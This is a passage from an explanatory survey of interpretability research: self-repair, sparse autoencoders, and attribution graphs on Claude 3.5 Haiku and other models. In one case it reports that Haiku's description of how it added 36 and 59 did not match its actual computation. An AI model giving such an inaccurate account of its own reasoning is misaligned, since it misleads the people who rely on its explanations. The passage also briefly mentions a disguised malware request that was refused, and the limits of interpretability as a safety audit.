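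Rescaling has a similar effect. Suppose the right word has a score of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. Removing the head lowers the score to 9.5, but it also shrinks the residual stream, which the model then scales back up. If this raises the score by 2%, to 9.69, the head appears to have contributed only 0.31. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to rescaling.

Some components lower the scores that earlier ones raise. If one component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. This effect is called self-repair, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it in the GPT-2 name circuit to two heads of this type.

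Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition explains self-repair generally. They studied four models judging whether statements were true. In each, they varied the signal λ in one or two important neurons from its normal value (1), through neutral (0), to the value for the opposite answer (−1). For 68 of the 81 later directions they tested, the contribution E to the judgement followed a straight line,

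E = c + γλ.

A backup that switched on only after damage would instead stay flat and then jump. In 52 of the 68, γ was negative, so the direction opposed the main signal even in the intact model. The weights also roughly indicated which directions would respond most strongly. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads the team could test also followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the main signal. If this holds widely, researchers can include the compensation in their explanation before they remove anything. But the study covered only these two tasks, and for the true-or-false task the team chose directions whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity.

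Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers look only at its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. To find backups, they measure each head's importance before and after removing the main heads, and look for the largest increases. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The method requires researchers to know the main heads already.

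Self-repair also isn't unique to language models. McGrath and colleagues cite earlier experiments on image networks with residual connections, in which layers often did not depend on one another. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so comparing it with GPT-2 doesn't separate the effects of language from those of architecture. GPT-3 also has hundreds of times as many neurons as InceptionV1, and an image model that large would be hard to study too.

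### Advantages of studying text

Text makes controlled experiments easier because a researcher can change one name in a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of true and false statements that differed only in the attribute they asserted. Isolating one property is harder in images, as Burgert and colleagues found when they tried to remove only the texture or only the shape from photographs. Hypotheses about text are also often easier to state. The rule for choosing between John and Mary, for example, is precise enough to test on thousands of sentences.

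Barez and colleagues consider transformers particularly suitable for mechanistic analysis because these models are modular and their components add their outputs to a shared stream. The same basic design is also used across language models, so a method developed for one can often be tried on another with little change.

Language models may also use more concepts that people recognise. They are trained on words that people already use to divide up the world, whereas much of what people see in a picture, such as the particular way light falls on cloth, has no common name. This expectation is reasonable, but the successes so far may exaggerate the difference. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may also use concepts for which people have no words, while most research looks for concepts humans readily understand. For example, researchers looked for a circuit that identifies indirect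 objects because grammar already had a name for them.

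## Can the concepts inside a large language model be separated?

To find features that a language model stores in superposition, researchers mainly use a sparse autoencoder, a separate, much simpler network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. They have used it to find features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic script and errors in computer code. They have also found that the list is incomplete and changes when they retrain the autoencoder.

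### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x of one layer at one token and processes them in three steps:

1. The *encoder* computes a strength for every entry in the list, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ), where the weights eᵢ and the bias bᵢ come from training.
2. These strengths form the *sparse code*. Most of them are zero.
3. The *decoder* has a direction dᵢ of length 1 for each entry. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant b, to get the reconstruction x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

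Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They call the entries features, although further tests are needed to show that the language model itself uses them.

The three directions from the last section, 120° apart in two dimensions, show why the second term is needed. Suppose feature 1 has strength 1, feature 2 has strength 0.5 and feature 3 is inactive, so the layer stores (0.75, 0.433). Suppose also that the decoder already has the right three directions, with b = 0 and λ = 0.1. The table compares three possible codes.

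| Code (f₁, f₂, f₃) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sparsity term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | (0.75, 0.433) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2, 1.5, 1 | (0.75, 0.433) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.75, 0, 0 | (0.75, 0) | 0.188 | 0.075 | 0.263 |

The first two codes reconstruct the activation perfectly, and so do infinitely many others, because adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the reconstruction. The correct code has a lower loss than the others only because of the sparsity term. An encoder produces the third code if its weights equal the decoder's directions and its biases are zero. Training can improve on that, but no single layer of ReLUs finds the correct code for every pair of active features.

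Slower methods can search for the best code separately for each input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, preferred the simple encoder, partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model's own layers cannot access.

The sparsity term causes shrinkage, which means that features' learned strengths are too low. If one feature has a true strength of 1 and λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest at a strength of 0.95. Newer designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, while BatchTopK shares a fixed number of active features across a batch, so that a complicated token can use more than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Gated autoencoders compute whether a feature is active separately from how strong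 it is. Barez and colleagues found no variant that is best in every setting.

### Labelling features and testing the labels

Training gives each feature a direction but not a label. To label a feature, researchers collect passages that activate it and look for what the passages have in common, or ask a language model to do so. They can then check the label by using it to predict the feature's activations on new text.

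Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried this on a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. A member of the team scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. A score of 0 meant that he could not guess what the feature or neuron represented, and scores above 8 indicated a fairly clear meaning. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

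One of the features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The neuron that best matches the feature responds to a mixture of other languages, so someone studying single neurons would have missed it.

A feature could still reflect a pattern in the text that the language model never uses. To test for this, researchers change the feature's strength and run the rest of the model, a method known as *steering*. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they fixed it at its highest observed value while the model was continuing a list of numbers, the model produced Arabic text. These results are independent evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations,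 not on their effects in later layers.

### From one layer to GPT-4

It was unclear whether a method tested on a one-layer model would work on a large one, such as a commercial chatbot. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Its three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each an average of fewer than 300 were active per token. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in both text and pictures.

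One feature responded to a misspelled variable name, division by zero and other faults in computer code, but not to similar typing errors in ordinary English. This suggests that it represents faults in code rather than typing errors in general. When the team set the feature to three times its maximum activation on a correct program, the model produced a false error message. When they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

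Such large values are far outside the feature's normal range, so they show that the direction can produce the behaviour, but not how much it contributes when the model runs normally. The labels also describe the strongest activations best. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online post, argues that most of the text that activates the bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. At lower strengths, the feature responds to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 had the same problem. The labels are still informative because strong activations affect the output most, but someone using the bridge feature to detect mentions of the bridge would have to choose the activation threshold carefully.

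Two weeks after the Claude results, OpenAI published an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used the TopK design and reduced the number of *dead* features, which never become active. Only 7% of the features in the GPT-4 autoencoder were dead, compared with about 65% in the largest Claude autoencoder.

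### Back to the curve detectors

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" InceptionV1 into a larger network with one neuron for each feature. Sparse autoencoders do something similar, one layer at a time. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained them on the network's first five layers and repeated the original tests with artificial curves. Some of the features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curve orientations that no single neuron covered.

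The method also separated some polysemantic neurons. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it mainly into three features: one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected this last feature was an autoencoder error. A larger sparsity penalty lowered the maximum activation of that feature and raised those of the two single-curve features, as one would expect if Gorton was right.

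Gorton describes the work as a very early report, and it presents selected examples rather than a survey of every feature. Still, months of careful work on individual neurons had missed these curve detectors. InceptionV1 was hard to interpret partly because researchers used neurons as the unit of analysis.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder's features can be easy to understand and still omit much of what the layer contains. The Claude autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. To find out how much the missing part matters, researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the language model's predictions become.

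When Gao and colleagues replaced a layer's activations in GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its computing power (OpenAI, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*, 2024). The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the layer's activations to zero. Gao and colleagues considered the comparison with training compute more natural, because setting the residual stream to zero ruins the predictions so thoroughly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

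Bricken and colleagues had used the measure based on zeros for their one-layer model. Their main autoencoder recovered 79% of the MLP layer's contribution, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. They expected further gains to require more and more features.

It is unclear whether larger autoencoders could eliminate the error. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the error fell predictably as the number of features grew, but a curve fitted the results much better when it included a remainder that would never disappear. The remainder could be noise, or structure that a sum of directions cannot capture. Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error. OpenAI suggested that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. Finding all the features might therefore be possible in principle but too expensive for a frontier model. Many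 of the 16 million features also had no clear pattern.

### Splitting and absorption

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how many it can learn. In an autoencoder with 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. They found three in an autoencoder with 4,096 features and many more in one with 16,384. This is called *feature splitting*. A feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing also split into narrower ones, including one for "the" in texts about machine learning.

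The narrower features can be real. The general feature made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next, while the machine learning feature favoured "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues suggested that there may be an ideal set of very specific features, and that a small autoencoder gives a useful summary of it. If so, researchers don't need to find the exact number of features. But they can't count a model's concepts by counting the features an autoencoder finds, because that number depends on the level of detail they chose.

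*Feature absorption* is a more serious problem for anyone using a feature as a detector. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S. It should activate on "short", but a more specific feature for the word "short" may activate instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles and both have strength 1. Two separate features then incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions reproduces the same activation at a strength of √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the single feature gives a lower loss.

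Checking only the examples where the "starts with S" feature is active would not reveal the errors, because they occur where it is inactive. Researchers can look for them with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the concept. If the probe detects the concept but the feature is inactive, another active feature may have absorbed it. But this method only works for concepts researchers have already thought of, whereas sparse autoencoders are attractive because they can find concepts nobody was looking for.

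### Readable features in untrained networks

Even a clear label does not show that a feature reflects something the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the label to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature.

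In many settings the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones, particularly in larger models. This can happen because a random network still gives the word "cat" a similar activation each time it appears. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "cat", and the label "the word cat" will be accurate. When the researchers gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

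The features in trained networks did differ from those in random ones. In later layers, they responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in random networks still responded to only one or a few. Bricken and colleagues saw a similar difference in their one-layer model. The random-network experiment is strong evidence against relying on average label scores, but weak evidence against features such as the one for errors in code, which responds to many different faults and changes the model's output in the expected way.

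Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on data whose true features they knew. They invented 3,200 features, gave them random directions in 100 dimensions, and activated about 20 at a time. Some features were common and others extremely rare. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

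When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three found almost none. So success depends heavily on the autoencoder's design, and an autoencoder can produce a decent reconstruction without finding the right features. The failure with rare features is especially worrying for language models, because much of the information they store is about people and things that seldom appear in text.

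The team also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding parts of them at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 for changing one fact without disturbing others, against 0.72. Standard tests therefore barely distinguish a fully trained autoencoder from a heavily restricted one. However, a good score from one of the restricted versions does not show that random directions work as well as trained ones, because its directions could move up to about 37° from their random starting points, far enough to pick up a large component of a real feature.

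### Does a second run find the same features?

If a language model had one definite list of features and sparse autoencoders found it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. It matched each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in the other, and counted the feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the partner's, where 1 means the same direction.

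The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were larger. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear, accurate labels, so a single run misses concepts that another would find. The older ReLU design was more consistent between runs than TopK, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders had reported more than 90% agreement. TopK had done better in the test with invented features, so the more consistent design may not be better at recovering the true features.

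In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of feature fails to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, by a looser standard that compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in hardly any.

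The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower frequency.

The individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space each time. Two autoencoders can divide the same region along different axes. If a model stores numbers around a circle, for example, no particular pair of axes is the correct one. This makes the disagreement between runs less alarming, since they may be describing the same structure. It also suggests that single directions are sometimes the wrong unit of analysis. However, the shared region has an effective dimension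 around 60% of the full space, so identifying it does not narrow things down very much.

Several groups have proposed ways to make the features more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. After a little more training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Some of its features became less stable during that training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. Other proposals include tying features to examples in the data and training the autoencoder on text written by the language model itself.

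Barez and colleagues describe a more drastic approach that fine-tunes the language model together with its autoencoder and forces the feature directions to be at right angles to one another. This makes the features easier to recover reliably, but it explains a modified model rather than the original.

### Which features steer the model?

By 2026, researchers at Anthropic were using sparse autoencoders to look for signs of safety problems in transcripts. But a long conversation can activate millions of features, many of them about grammar or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, averaged the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder. In one example, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. An ordinary autoencoder mostly found features for digits and arithmetic, while the one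 trained on averages found a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles.

They then asked a language model to compare the two methods. It chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to identify the right turn out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with averaged features, compared with 95% with ordinary features, which preserve more of the exact wording. Auditors who want a summary of a conversation may therefore need a different list of features than auditors who want the details.

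A feature with a relevant label may have no effect on the behaviour researchers care about. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model what colour grass is and found two active features that both seemed to be about green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature turned out to be about the numerical codes for colours on web pages. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

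The team found the difference by looking at which later features each one influences. They tested this approach on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the answer to a particular question. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the team scored the position of the right feature from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5. With examples of the text that activates each feature, the score was 0.457. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes lowered it only to 0.446, but also adding each feature's connections to later features lowered it to 0.355.

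The researchers deliberately chose features that are hard to tell apart, so labels will often do better than these scores suggest. The features also came from cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but approximate a model's computations instead of reconstructing its activations. Anthropic presents both updates as preliminary. Still, the green example shows why a label based on what activates a feature cannot replace an experiment on what the feature does.

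### Many concepts, but no complete list

There is strong evidence that some individual concepts can be separated. The features for Arabic script and for errors in code respond to the right inputs, and changing their strengths alters the model's output in ways that match their labels. No one has shown that a collection of such features is complete, or that it is the only correct one.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that a longer list of features would settle the question. Barez and colleagues note that methods from dictionary learning, the older field behind sparse autoencoders, can be guaranteed to recover the true directions when those directions overlap little. In large language models they probably overlap a lot, and different combinations of features can then produce the same activation. Barez and colleagues recommend treating an autoencoder's features as one valid approximation, and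 comparing several methods when safety depends on the result. A linear probe may be more reliable for a concept chosen in advance.

An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. If a researcher looks through 34 million features and finds none for deception, the concept may be too rare for the autoencoder to have learned, or another feature may have absorbed it.

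## Can a large language model's steps be traced?

Explaining how a language model gets from a question to its answer requires knowing both its features and how they act on one another. Researchers partly worked this out by hand for GPT-2 small's choice between the names John and Mary. Since 2023 they have tried to do the same for much larger models.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions because smaller models could not do them. Chinchilla picked the right letter 68% of the time, while a seven-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller model scored 32% when the researchers tested it on the text of the answers instead of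 the letters, so it had some of the knowledge but could not use it to pick the right letter. The team studied only how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it determines which answer is right.

The researchers first measured how much each component directly raised the score of the correct letter. Just 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. The researchers then ran the model on one question but replaced these components' activations with those from another question with a different answer. The model mostly switched to the second question's letter.

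The most interesting of the 32 heads are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and raise its score. Their queries use information that earlier heads gather from the text of the right answer. Of the rest of the 32, some attend to all four letters about equally, some attend mostly to one fixed letter, and some seem to amplify information that is already there.

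To find out what that information is, the team compressed the queries and keys of the correct letter heads into three dimensions without harming performance. In one head, the keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query for each answer pointed towards the matching corner. The researchers guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, so that B means "second". If so, the same explanation should work for other labels.

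The result held when they changed the punctuation or removed the introductory sentence. When they replaced the letters A to D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly and the correct letter heads did not seem to help. So the older methods could find the important components in a model about 600 times larger than GPT-2 small, but the team's description of what those components compute was only partly right.

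### A readable stand-in for the model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) explains a model's steps in terms of features instead of heads and layers. Sparse autoencoders are not enough for this. They show which features are present before and after an MLP layer, but explaining how the first set leads to the second still requires going through the layer's neurons. A *transcoder* replaces those neurons. It reads the layer's input and predicts its output using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Replacing the MLP layers with transcoders gives a *replacement model*.

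Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. With x(ℓ) for the stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for the strengths of that layer's features and ŷ(ℓ) for the predicted MLP output,

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

where training sets the matrices E and D to make the predictions accurate and the features sparse.

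Letting features skip layers makes the explanation shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced that chain to features in the first layer. But it omitted a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other, so the shorter explanation is less faithful if the original model contains that loop.

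The replacement model is a rough copy. In an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had ten million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The team left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted very confidently.) Small errors in early layers grow in later ones. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model with two corrections:

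- They add an *error term* wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output, to make up the difference.
- They freeze the attention patterns, so each head attends exactly where it did in the original model. They also freeze the rescaling between steps.

The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is built in, so it is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

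The corrections also make it easy to calculate how much one feature influences another. A feature with strength a, connected to a later feature by weight w, contributes a × w to the later feature's input, which is the sum of all such contributions. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. For example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for naming a capital and 1 from an error term. The graph accounts for the whole input of 6, but one sixth of it comes from the error term, which nobody can interpret.

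Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The team removes the parts of the graph that influence the output least, which typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 80% of the explained behaviour. A researcher then groups features that play similar roles.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas or by using a memorised link between the two cities.

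The graph contains both routes. In the longer one:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital.
3. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin".

Weaker evidence for memorisation comes from arrows that run directly from the Dallas features to Austin.

The graph describes the stand-in, so the team tested it on Haiku itself by pushing groups of features below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the capital-naming features, and Haiku answered with other state capitals. When the team suppressed the capital-naming features, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

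They also identified the features for California, using a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer. The swap shows that the later steps can use whichever state the features represent, but it doesn't show how much of the ordinary answer comes through this route rather than the memorised link. Some swaps to places other than US states needed much stronger activation, which suggests that the mechanism is partly specific to states.

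### Rhymes and sums

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although the team had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only at the last word. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku ended the second line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.

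In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or Haiku may not always plan.

For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel calculations. One estimates the answer at about 92. The other finds the last digit, 5, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, with the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. When asked how it had reached 95, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying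 the 1, which does not match the graph.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in very different texts. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995 by effectively adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Haiku has a general mechanism for adding last digits, which a graph for one sum could not have shown.

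These are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate is subjective and comes from the method's developers. When a graph is useful, an experienced researcher can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within two hours, although checking it takes longer. Training the transcoder takes a lot of compute, but researchers do it only once per model.

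### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but omits the important step, in which an induction head finds the name by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chooses (B), 1945, and the graph shows little more than that it copied the B. It doesn't explain why the model attended to that option, the step that Lieberum and colleagues had studied in Chinchilla.

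Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. If a head's query and key are each a sum of contributions from features, its attention score splits into pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · kⱼ,

where qᵢ is what feature i contributes to the query and kⱼ is what feature j contributes to the key. Researchers can then see which pairs led the head to attend to a token. The difficulty is the number of pairs. With 235 active features at each of two tokens, the average for Haiku's largest transcoder, one head could have about 55,000.

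Error terms can also make a graph useless. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious limitation for safety work, which often involves strange inputs that were rare in the transcoder's training data.

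The graphs also omit inactive features, although these can matter. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that these features are missing from the graph, for instance by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person.

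Each graph covers only one prompt. In principle, the weights between transcoder features describe how those features interact on every prompt, but interference adds many connections that have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues made a readable map of these weights for two-digit addition by including only the features active on such sums. For most other behaviour, they found the connections hard to understand.

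Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method to declare a model safe. If it found no sign of a problem, they would be only slightly more confident that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

Outsiders cannot check these findings directly because they cannot inspect Haiku's weights, but they can try the method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for building attribution graphs on popular models whose weights are public. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath later presented replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

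### Training models to be readable

Researchers can train a model to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling it afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others, which discourages superposition.

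The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activations. These circuits consist of single neurons and single entries in the lists of numbers that components read and write, which are much smaller units than attention heads. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar overall loss.

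The researchers also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary for these tasks, at least when average activations replace the removed parts.

The circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy the mark's type to the end of the text. There, a positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

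Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the circuit implies that the model should fail on long lists. The model did fail on them, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is stronger evidence of understanding than explaining behaviour the researchers had already seen.

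Gao and colleagues studied three circuits in this detail, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. On harder tasks, the models still spread some concepts over several neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports a broader check of single weights, in which a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually. This is not true of ordinary models.

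The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match the efficiency of ordinary ones, and did not manage to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Taking the weights apart

Researchers can also take apart the weights of an ordinary model, rather than its activations. *Parameter decomposition* splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces,

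W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes to another, u. Given the activation x, it outputs (v · x)u. If v is (1, 1) and x is (1, −1), then v · x is 0, so the piece outputs zero.

The aim is to split the model into pieces so that each input needs only a few of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also requires that removing any combination of the unneeded pieces leaves the output unchanged. Removing them all at once would be a weaker test, because if one piece adds 2 to a score and another subtracts 2, removing both has no effect even though the model uses both. An earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tested random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the combinations that change the output most.

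The largest language model that anyone had fully decomposed by July 2026 had four layers and 67 million parameters. This method split it into about 10,000 working pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. The method also works on attention layers, where it found pieces that span several heads. For example, the model uses more than one head to look at the previous token, so someone who studied the heads one by one would see only part of how it does this.

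When the team kept only the pieces that mattered for each token, the model predicted as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 10% on the same measure while replacing a single layer, but the models differ so much in size that the comparison is loose. The decomposition withstood a short search for damaging combinations fairly well, but a search eight times longer ruined the predictions, so some of the pieces labelled unimportant do matter together. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack. In an online forum summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they also wrote that their results cast doubt on many circuits found with less demanding tests.

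### Larger models or stricter tests

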